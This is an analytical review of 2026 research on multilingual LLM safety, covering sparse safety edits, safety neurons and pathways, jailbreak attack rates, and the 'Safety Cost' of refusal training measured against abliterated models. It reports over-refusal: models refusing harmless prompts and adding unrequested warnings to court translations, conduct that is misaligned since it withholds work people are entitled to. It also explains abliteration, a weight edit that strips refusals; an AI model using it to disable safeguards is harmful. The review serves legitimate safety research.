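Liang and colleagues also tested what prevents "over-alignment", meaning an edit that damages ordinary ability. They removed two components of the method, one at a time, in Llama 3.2 1B. The "utility anchor" appears to be the penalty on harmless prompts. "Regular", which they don't define, may be the penalty on the size of the edit.

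| Version | Unsafe answers (%) | MGSM (%) | M-MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.3 | 18.6 | 26.5 |
| Both components | 17.5 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| "Regular" only | 17.3 | 11.0 | 26.0 |
| Utility anchor only | 68.6 | 0.1 | 24.2 |

Without the utility anchor, the model was as safe as with both components but solved 40% fewer maths problems, so the anchor helps preserve maths ability. Liang and colleagues describe the version without the anchor as better at preserving ability but less safe, which doesn't match their figures. With the anchor alone, the model could no longer do maths and became far less safe, as one might expect if nothing limited the size of the edit.

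Without the utility anchor, the exam score fell by only 1.2 points despite the loss in maths, because the model was already scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Finding safety units by subtraction

The other approach is to train units that matter for refusals in several languages. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, a different team from the one that studied neurons in maths models, look for such units in the attention layers. For each language they use 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers. They measure how much the model's output changes when they switch off each neuron, and list the top 3% in every layer for each set of prompts. They then subtract the second list from the first:

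safety neurons = (top 3% for refusals) − (top 3% for ordinary answers)

The neurons that remain in both a given language and English are that language's shared safety neurons.

In a hypothetical layer of 10,000 neurons, each list would contain 300. The team found that the lists overlap by more than 90%, so subtracting the shared neurons would leave fewer than 30 safety neurons. A neuron ranked 290th for refusals and 310th for ordinary answers would be one of them, even though it matters about equally for both. Subtraction therefore doesn't guarantee that a safety neuron is unimportant for ordinary answers.

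The overlap figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation of the safety gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute weak safety in languages such as Bengali to a shortage of safety neurons. But the lists overlap by 94.7% in English and 91.0% in Bengali, averaged over three models. If the lists are equally long, removing the shared neurons should leave more safety neurons in Bengali than in English.

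Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, start with a similar subtraction in the feed-forward network, the other main part of each layer. They then keep only the neurons that are linked to a safety neuron in an adjacent layer. In one kind of link, the two neurons are active together, and more consistently on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. In the other, changing the first neuron alters the second more than changing a random neuron would. The linked neurons form a safety pathway, and the part that a language has in common with English is its shared pathway.

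Both teams checked their choice by suppressing the units, which weakened refusals much more than suppressing random units did.

They then fine-tuned the models on English refusals and their translations, updating only the weights of the English safety neurons or the English pathway, which include all the shared units. These weights were less than 1% of the total.

### Safety results and the random control

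On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, training the pathways reduced the attack success rate against Gemma-2-9B from 12.32% to 2.29%, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. The rate fell from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili.

Miao and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights matters by training the same number of randomly chosen units on the same data. They also compared full training and LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. The table shows the percentage of MultiJail attacks that succeeded, averaged over 12 languages.

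| Weights trained | Share of weights | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Random units | 0.46–0.71% | 9.6 | 26.9 | 9.0 |
| Safety pathways | 0.46–0.71% | 2.5 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| LoRA | 1.05–1.18% | 2.5 | 24.9 | 5.9 |
| All | 100% | 8.7 | 24.5 | 8.9 |

In Gemma and Qwen, the pathways produced a large improvement and random units only a small one, which is good evidence that the search finds something relevant to safety. In Llama, random units produced about 85% of the improvement, so the choice of units mattered much less.

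The comparison with full training is less reliable. Full training barely helped Qwen3-8B here, but Zhang and colleagues found that it cut the same model's rate from 19.9% to 9.3%. In their comparison with LoRA, LoRA's scores for Gemma and Llama are identical on both safety benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

Miao and colleagues also left one language at a time out of the training data and tested Gemma in that language. Attack success on MultiJail fell from 10.10% to 3.87% on average across five held-out languages.

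| Held-out language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.02 | 7.30 |
| Korean | 10.16 | 1.90 |
| Afrikaans | 4.44 | 2.86 |
| Hungarian | 9.21 | 4.44 |
| Nepali | 13.65 | 2.86 |

The safety gains seem to extend to languages outside the training data, but the Bengali result is uncertain. On the same benchmark, the untrained model's rate in Bengali is 13.0% in this test and 20.3% in the main results, a gap larger than the improvement attributed to training.

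Some of the uncertainty may come from GPT-4o, which labelled the replies. It agreed with another safety classifier on 97% of the English replies but on only 65% to 67% of those in Swahili, Nepali and Bengali.

Training the same units on English refusals alone had opposite effects in the two studies. The success rate of MultiJail attacks on Gemma fell from 12.3% to 3.9% in the pathway study but rose from 10.9% to 23.5% in the neuron study. Training a few weights only on English may therefore make a model less safe in other languages, though it doesn't always.

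### Maths scores held up, but refusals sometimes rose

Pathway training raised Llama's average MGSM score across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili from 40.67% to 40.93%, and Qwen3-8B's from 34.13% to 35.33%. Scores on the multilingual exam changed by less than half a point.

The neuron study had similar results. Gemma's MGSM score rose from 54.7% to 55.5% and Qwen's from 55.1% to 56.4%, while Qwen's exam score fell from 85.0% to 84.1%. Zhang and colleagues don't report these scores for Llama.

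They contrast this with full training, which reduced Gemma's exam score from 79.0% to 12.9%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the fully trained model had probably stopped giving valid answers, and almost any milder method would look good by comparison.

Neither study gives maths or exam scores for models in which randomly chosen units were trained, so it is unclear whether the scores held up because the teams chose the right weights or because they changed so few.

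The training data consisted only of refusals, so over-refusal was a risk. Miao and colleagues tested for it with XSTest, a set of English prompts that includes harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How do I kill a computer process?" The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | XSTest | Multilingual exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.08 → 0.40 |
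| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.40 → 4.00 | 0.00 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.60 → 5.60 | 0.24 → 0.24 |

They conclude that refusal rates stay low and comparable to the original models' rates. This is accurate for Gemma and Llama, but Qwen refused three and a half times as many borderline prompts as before. If the team used all 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, refusals rose from 4 to 14, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Qwen's refusals of exam questions didn't change, so testing only ordinary questions would have missed the increase.

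Updating even fewer weights can have a larger effect. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used only English safety data to train about 0.03% of the weights in models that accept both images and text. The table shows results for Gemma-3-4B. The last column is the number of refusals out of 218 harmless requests about images.

| Weights trained | MGSM (%) | Harmless requests refused |
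|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 4 |
| Selected safety neurons (0.03%) | 56.0 | 20 |
| LoRA (0.16%) | 47.9 | 16 |
| All | 46.3 | 19 |

In Gemma, the selective update avoided nearly all the damage to maths but none of the over-refusal. This makes sense if over-refusal comes mainly from what the model learns from the data rather than from how many weights change. The same method left Qwen's refusals almost unchanged, at 15 before and 14 after. Shi and colleagues used a learning rate more than twice as high for Gemma as for Qwen, which may explain part of the difference.

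### Fewer weights don't always mean less damage

In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure side effects more directly. They searched for safety neurons separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, and called the ones common to all six the safety kernel. They then trained models with LoRA on the same multilingual data, letting each run change a different set of outputs in the feed-forward layers. All figures are percentages, and "harmful" is the attack success rate on MultiJail.

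| Outputs that training could alter | Qwen3-8B: harmful | MMLU | MGSM | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 16.4 | 72.6 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| All | 5.5 | 71.3 | 44.4 | 4.7 | 65.9 | 38.1 |
| English safety neurons | 8.3 | 72.3 | 45.0 | 6.8 | 67.1 | 43.9 |
| Safety neurons of any of the six languages | 6.4 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 4.9 | 67.2 | 46.2 |
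| Safety neurons common to all six | 7.5 | 72.4 | 58.0 | 5.3 | 67.0 | 46.1 |

The English set and the common set are the same size, about 0.12% of the outputs in Qwen. Training the English set lowered Qwen's MGSM score by 11 points, nearly as much as unrestricted training did. Training the common set didn't lower the score, and neither did training the set of neurons belonging to any of the six languages, which is about eleven times as large. So the number of altered outputs doesn't predict the damage. The pattern in Llama is the same but weaker.

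The reason isn't obvious. The largest set presumably includes the English safety neurons, and training it did no harm, which counts against the idea that changing those neurons hurts maths because they also help with reasoning. Training may change a small, poorly suited set more drastically to reach the same goal. Xie and colleagues report one result per setting, so part of the difference could be chance.

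Their result conflicts with the two earlier studies, which trained units chosen from English in the same Qwen model and found no loss on MGSM. The studies define a safety neuron differently, and one looked in the attention layers rather than the feed-forward layers. The research teams overlap, so agreement between their papers on other points is weaker evidence than independent replications would be.

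MMLU again proved a poor detector of damage. When Qwen lost 11 points on MGSM, its exam score fell by only 0.3.

### Does "capability preserved" follow?

The next table lists the side-effect results for each method's largest Qwen model. Scores and refusal rates are percentages before and after the intervention.

| Method | Model | MGSM | MMLU or a multilingual version | Harmless prompts refused | No reported results for |
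|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | Qwen2-7B | – | 70.3 → 70.3 | – | Fluency, language of the reply, refusals of harmless prompts |
| Sparse weight editing | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 → 31.6 | 49.4 → 49.2 | – | Fluency, language of the reply, refusals of harmless prompts |
| Shared safety neurons | Qwen3-8B | 55.1 → 56.4 | 85.0 → 84.1 | One borderline example, answered | Fluency, language of the reply, refusal rates on harmless prompts |
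| Shared safety pathways | Qwen3-8B | 34.1 → 35.3 | 58.9 → 59.3 | 1.6 → 5.6 | Fluency, language of the reply, borderline prompts outside English |
| Safety Kernel | Qwen3-8B | 56.0 → 58.0 | 72.6 → 72.4 | – | Fluency, language of the reply, refusals of harmless prompts |

The evidence supports only the claim that, in most of the models tested, changing a small, well-chosen set of weights barely changed average scores on exam questions and school maths. For Soteria, this probably holds only for English exam questions. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a related method that transplants whole layers from a safer model. The tests it passed were also of knowledge, reading comprehension and maths.

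Even the maths scores should be read with some caution. The same untrained Qwen3-8B scored 34.1% on MGSM in one study and 56.0% in another, so the result depends heavily on the languages and the test set-up. Safety training also sometimes raises the score, as when MPO, a multilingual preference-training method that Liang and colleagues used for comparison, took Qwen2.5-7B from 32.0% to 38.4%. Refusal training is unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic, so the score probably depends partly on how the model presents its answers. If so, a small gain from presentation could hide a small loss in mathematical ability.

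Averages can also hide damage in a single language, and some languages had no capability test. Zhang et al. and Miao et al. both trained on refusals in Afrikaans and Nepali but did not test maths or knowledge in either language.

Stable exam scores don't show that the models still write well or reply in the user's language. Exam scores also held up in the RefusEU experiments, even though many replies switched language, and none of the studies in the table mentions checking the language of the working in maths answers. The methods that train shared units may cause less language switching, because supervised fine-tuning on translated refusals directly trains the model to reply in the right language. Miao and colleagues print refusals in Afrikaans, Swahili and Korean that all match the language of the prompt, but three chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

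The missing tests matter most for sparse weight editing. Its formula limits changes on clearly harmless prompts, so side effects are least likely on exam and maths questions. The edit acts most strongly on prompts that look harmful. If it turned the replies to those prompts into nonsense, a safety judge might still label them safe, as happened after the strong edits that Dong and colleagues tested. The edit could also act strongly on harmless Thai questions that look harmful, such as those about medicine doses or household poisons, and no test covered such questions.

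It also remains unclear whether it is better to edit the model separately for each language or make one change shared across languages. Only Soteria compares the two directly. Separate edits were a little safer in most models, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't compare the side effects. There is better evidence for training shared units, including maths tests in several languages and at least one measurement of over-refusal. Shared training also leaves a developer with one model to test, whereas separate edits for 12 languages produce 12 models, each of which could fail in a different way.

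## Does safety training cost some languages more than others?

Exam scores can miss a loss of quality in everyday answers, so Yoon and colleagues compared answers from models with and without safety training, in English and other languages. They conclude that safety training consistently reduces answer quality more for people who write in other languages than for those who write in English. Their figures clearly support this for two of the four models tested and show the opposite for another.

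### How Safety Cost works

To measure Safety Cost, a judge model compares the released model's answer to each harmless prompt with the answer from a version without refusals. The cost in a language is the share of comparisons that the version without refusals wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The marginal cost is the difference from English:

marginal cost of L = Cost(L) − Cost(English)

Suppose the judge compares 100 pairs of Thai answers and prefers the version without refusals 40 times, prefers the released model 30 times, and calls 30 ties. Each tie counts as half, so the Thai cost is 40 + 15 = 55%. If the English counts are 25, 45 and 30, the English cost is 40%, and the marginal cost of Thai is +15 points.

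A cost of 50% means the judge has no overall preference. Below 50%, it prefers the released model, so by this measure the safety training has not made the model worse. The scoring gives a slight win less weight than a clear one, and the judge sees each pair in both orders.

Comparing two versions of one model in the same language should cancel out differences in basic ability.

### Why an abliterated model, and why alarming prompts

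The ideal comparison would be with a model that had the same training minus the safety part, but developers rarely release one. The raw pretrained model is a poor substitute because it often fails to follow instructions at all. Yoon and colleagues therefore used abliterated versions published by huihui-ai.

Abliteration starts from a refusal direction v, scaled to length one, and changes each weight matrix W that adds to the model's activations:

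W′ = W − v vᵀ W

After the change, the matrix can no longer add anything along v. The change involves no further training, so the abliterated model doesn't pick up a new writing style from new examples.

The team needed prompts that would trigger the model's caution but still deserved a full answer. This ruled out harmful requests, as well as exam questions, which rarely trigger caution. The team took 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of OR-Bench that models are especially likely to refuse. GPT-4o translated the prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers.

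The judge's instructions are to reward information and ignore whether an answer complies with safety policy. Some of the measured drop in performance may therefore be reasonable caution. In one printed example, Llama declines to describe how people made homemade explosives in past conflicts, and the judge counts this as a clear loss.

### Four models, three patterns

The table gives the Safety Cost in per cent, averaged over the three benchmarks.

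| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |
| Average marginal cost | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

For Gemma and Qwen2.5, safety training has worse side effects in all five other languages than in English. For Llama, there is almost no difference on average, and for Qwen3, the side effects are worst in English.

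In Gemma and Qwen2.5, however, the cost is below 50% in every language. The judge preferred Gemma's original English answers to the abliterated ones more than four times out of five. Safety training is unlikely to have made the English answers that much more helpful, so abliteration probably made them worse. The marginal cost in these two models therefore means that the original's advantage over the abliterated version is smaller outside English.

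The team switched off Qwen3's ability to reason at length before answering for the figures above. The full table in the appendix has different figures for Qwen3, probably with reasoning switched on. There, the decline is 41.3% in English and averages 40.2% in the other five languages, so the reversal nearly disappears.

The appendix covers French and Ukrainian, which the main analysis leaves out. Llama's cost in French is 60.4%, its highest in any language. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Llama's low cost in Thai reflects Meta's official support for the language, but Meta supports French too. The original Llama refused 33% of the French prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and 10% of the English ones.

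*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in French when it tested models on translating and summarising disturbing passages from Swiss court rulings. Llama-3.3-70B refused 13.6% of the translations into French, and between 1.9% and 5.4% of those into German, Italian or English. As with over-refusal in the 60-language tests, the language with the most refusals depends on the model.

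### Is protection weaker where the cost is higher?

Yoon and colleagues also measured how much safety training reduces unsafe answers in each language. They gave both versions the harmful prompts in MultiJail and subtracted the original model's rate of unsafe answers from the abliterated version's. In English, for example, abliterated Gemma gave unsafe answers to 83.8% of prompts and the original to 5.4%, a difference of 78.4 points.

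They say that most of the other languages face a "double penalty", meaning that they gain less than English and also have a higher Safety Cost. In their tables, this is true of nine of the 20 combinations of model and language.

| Model | Combinations with a double penalty | Shortfall in safety gain (points) | Marginal cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean | 3.8 to 5.7 | 1.8 to 4.6 |
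| Qwen2.5-72B | Vietnamese, Thai | 1.3 to 2.5 | 11.6 to 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean | 1.0 to 2.2 | 16.1 to 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | – | – |

No model clearly shows both weaker protection and greater side effects in some languages. A percentage point in this test is only about three prompts, so small differences could be chance. Llama's protection seems weaker in some languages, with unsafe answers to 16.2% of Vietnamese prompts and 7.9% of English ones, but its extra side effects are small enough to be chance. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the extra side effects are large, but the weaker protection could be chance.

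Yoon and colleagues propose that the safety training has less effect on Qwen3 outside English. If training doesn't make a model more cautious in Thai, it won't worsen the model's answers to harmless Thai prompts, but it will also protect less against harmful ones. The evidence for this is strongest in Korean, where the original Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 6.7% in English. The rates in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai were close to the English rate, and the rate in Chinese was only 3.5%. Weak protection therefore can't easily explain why the side effect was more than ten points smaller in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai than in English.

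### Worse answers without a refusal

Refusals explain the higher Safety Cost outside English on the hardest prompts but not on the milder ones. On OR-Bench-Hard, Gemma's average refusal rate in the other five languages was 20.0 percentage points higher than in English, and its Safety Cost was 24.0 points higher. On the ordinary OR-Bench prompts, its refusal rate was only 5.8 points higher, but its Safety Cost was 19.7 points higher. Each extra refusal per 100 prompts can raise Safety Cost by at most one point, so most of the 19.7-point gap must come from pairs in which both versions answered.

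To find out what separated those answers, the team used GPT-4.1 to label the reasons in the judge's explanations. The most common reasons were that the better answer was more practical or covered more of the topic, followed by accuracy and clarity. In one example, the judge slightly preferred the abliterated Qwen2.5's list of 14 checks for a security camera to the original model's list of 10. The mix of reasons was similar in every language and model.

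Yoon and colleagues infer that safety training makes answers less informative and less accurate. But they don't say that they limited this analysis to pairs that the abliterated version won, and the original versions of Gemma and Qwen2.5 won most comparisons. The labels therefore don't establish that safety training removed the missing detail. They may mainly reflect this judge's criteria, which would also explain why they barely vary.

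In the Swiss court study, Gemma 4 31B refused only 0.2% of translations but added a warning or comment about the content to 26.5%. A court clerk who needs a faithful translation would have to remove these additions. Gemma added them to 41.2% of its translations into English and 20.2% to 23.4% of those into the other languages. Apertus 70B added them to 20.4% of its translations into English and at most 5.7% of those into the others. By this measure, safety training harms translation into English most in both models. Wuhrmann and colleagues chose the most disturbing passages they could find, so the rates would be much lower in routine work.

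### A controlled test in which English pays most

Because an abliterated model only approximates one without safety training, Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the pretrained Qwen3-8B, each on 80,000 examples.

- Both copies trained on the same 60,000 ordinary instructions, divided equally among the six languages.
- The safety copy also trained on 20,000 English safety examples.
- The control copy instead trained on another 20,000 ordinary instructions in the six languages.

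The safety examples came from two public datasets. WildJailbreak, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. CoCoNot is used to teach models when to decline a request and when not to.

The next table compares the resulting Safety Cost with that of the released Qwen3-32B, which the team measured through abliteration.

| Language | Trained pair, 8B | Released model, 32B |
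|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Average without English | 41.6 | 47.9 |

Safety training harms performance in English most in both columns, the opposite of the paper's headline claim. Yoon and colleagues again explain this by saying that safety training engages less outside English. They expected the controlled test to match Qwen3 rather than Gemma because it uses a Qwen3 model. They attribute the large difference in Chinese to the released model's more extensive safety training in that language, but can't check this because its training data is not public.

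The test confirms that a language gap can appear without abliteration. It is also the most direct evidence here on English-only safety training, and it suggests that this training makes harmless answers less helpful mainly in English.

The Thai result gives weaker support to the explanation. If the safety training had had no effect in Thai, the two copies would have answered about equally well, and the cost would have been close to 50%. Instead it was 39.5%, so the judge preferred the copy with safety training. Something in the English safety data seems to have improved answers in the other four languages, perhaps the full, helpful replies to its harmless prompts. The paper doesn't report how often each copy refused or gave unsafe answers, which would show directly whether the safety training worked less well outside English.

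Besides safety, the two copies also differ in the language of their additional examples, which were in six languages for the control copy but all in English for the safety copy. The safety copy was therefore trained on fewer ordinary instructions in each language. If anything, this should have made its Thai and Arabic answers worse, so it can't explain why the judge preferred them. A better-matched control would have used 20,000 ordinary English examples.

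The test excludes Korean because the 8B copies often produced short, broken Korean text with faulty word spacing. The released 32B model writes normal Korean. Yoon and colleagues don't report whether one copy was worse than the other, so it is unclear whether the English safety data contributed to the problem.

The controlled test did not cover Gemma or Qwen2.5, the two models that produced the main result. Confirming that result would require training a similar pair of models from one of those families.

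Another way to avoid abliteration is to compare the checkpoints that some developers publish after each stage of training. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, did this with survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 35.7% after the final stage. The answers it did give were at least as close to those of real survey respondents, scoring 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.67 after the final stage on a scale from 0 to 1. This counts against the idea that safety training makes answers less accurate, although the model only had to give a rating and the later stages trained it on much more than safety.

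In the same study, the effect of language on refusals depended on how the prompt was worded. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish reduced refusals when the model was told to imagine being from a country, but increased them when it was asked how an average person there would respond.

### How far to trust the judge

Three native speakers each reviewed about 100 pairs, in English, Korean and Chinese. They agreed with GPT-5-mini on 77% to 78% of verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. When neither the person nor the model called a tie, they chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time.

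This is good agreement, but it is based on one person per language and doesn't cover Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai. Other research gives reason to check those languages too. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that models comparing two answers in the same language were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites an average agreement across languages of only about 0.3 on a similar scale.

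A judge that is unreliable in Thai would bias the comparison towards a higher cost in Thai. Random verdicts give a cost of 50%, so the more the judge guesses, the closer the Thai figure moves to 50%, while Gemma's English cost is only 17.5%.

Two checks suggest that guessing isn't the main cause. When the team translated Chinese, Korean and Thai answers into English and had the judge compare them again, the average result changed by less than one percentage point. With a stronger judge, GPT-5.2, the gaps were slightly smaller but the languages ranked in the same order.

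### What an uneven baseline would do

Abliteration could bias the results if it affects some languages more than others. If it damages English answers more than Thai ones, the abliterated model loses more often in English. This lowers the estimated harm from safety training in English, so Thai appears to be harmed more even if safety training affected both languages equally. If abliteration damages Thai answers more, the estimated harm to Thai relative to English is too low.

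Abliteration might also fail to remove some of the model's caution in Thai. The two versions would then give more similar answers, which would move the Thai cost towards 50%. In Gemma, this would again exaggerate the gap with English. In a language where safety training does enough harm to put the true cost well above 50%, it would hide part of that harm.

Abliteration seems to remove refusals about equally well in the languages tested. Abliterated Gemma refused none of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts in any language, and abliterated Qwen2.5 refused at most 4%. Ivanova also found that removing the English refusal direction works broadly across languages, though adding it has uneven effects. Llama is a less convincing baseline because its abliterated version gave unsafe answers to only about a third of harmful prompts.

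Removing refusals also changes other behaviour. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two newer Gemma and Qwen models and their abliterated versions from huihui-ai predict whether shares would rise or fall, a task that none of them refused. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Stated confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. When Wuhrmann and colleagues abliterated Llama-3.3-70B themselves, the model lost only 0.7 points on the MMLU exam questions but 7.1 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Neither study compares these changes between languages.

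Yoon and colleagues compared abliteration's effects across languages using ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Qwen2.5's score fell by 2.5 points in English and by at most 1.4 in the other five languages, which would slightly exaggerate its marginal cost. Gemma's fell by 2.5 points in English and by 3.0 to 4.8 in the others, which would understate its marginal cost. These differences are much smaller than the gaps in Safety Cost.

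They then repeated the pairwise comparison on 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger caution. Qwen2.5's average marginal cost fell from +10.9 points to −0.1, and Gemma's from +19.3 to +6.2. About a third of Gemma's gap therefore remains when safety should play no part.

Answer length also matters. Abliterated Gemma's English answers were typically 71% as long as the original's, while in the other languages the two versions' answers were about the same length. When the team kept only pairs of similar length, the marginal cost fell to +13.3 in Gemma and +8.0 in Qwen2.5. If the length effect is separate from the gap on ordinary instructions, subtracting both leaves only about seven points of Gemma's original 19.3. The true figure may well be higher, because the two effects probably overlap and longer answers are often longer because they are more complete.

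Abliteration may change English answers more than answers in other languages, an explanation that Yoon and colleagues don't consider. In Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the two versions' answers differ most in length in English, and the Safety Cost is also furthest from 50% in English. This would make other languages look worse off than English in Gemma and Qwen2.5, where the English Safety Cost is below 50%, and better off in Qwen3, where it is above 50%.

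The check on ordinary instructions is evidence against this explanation but can't rule it out. Abliteration removes whatever the model would have added along the refusal direction, and the model probably adds more for alarming prompts than for ordinary ones. The side effects of abliteration could therefore be concentrated on the prompts that Yoon and colleagues used to measure Safety Cost.
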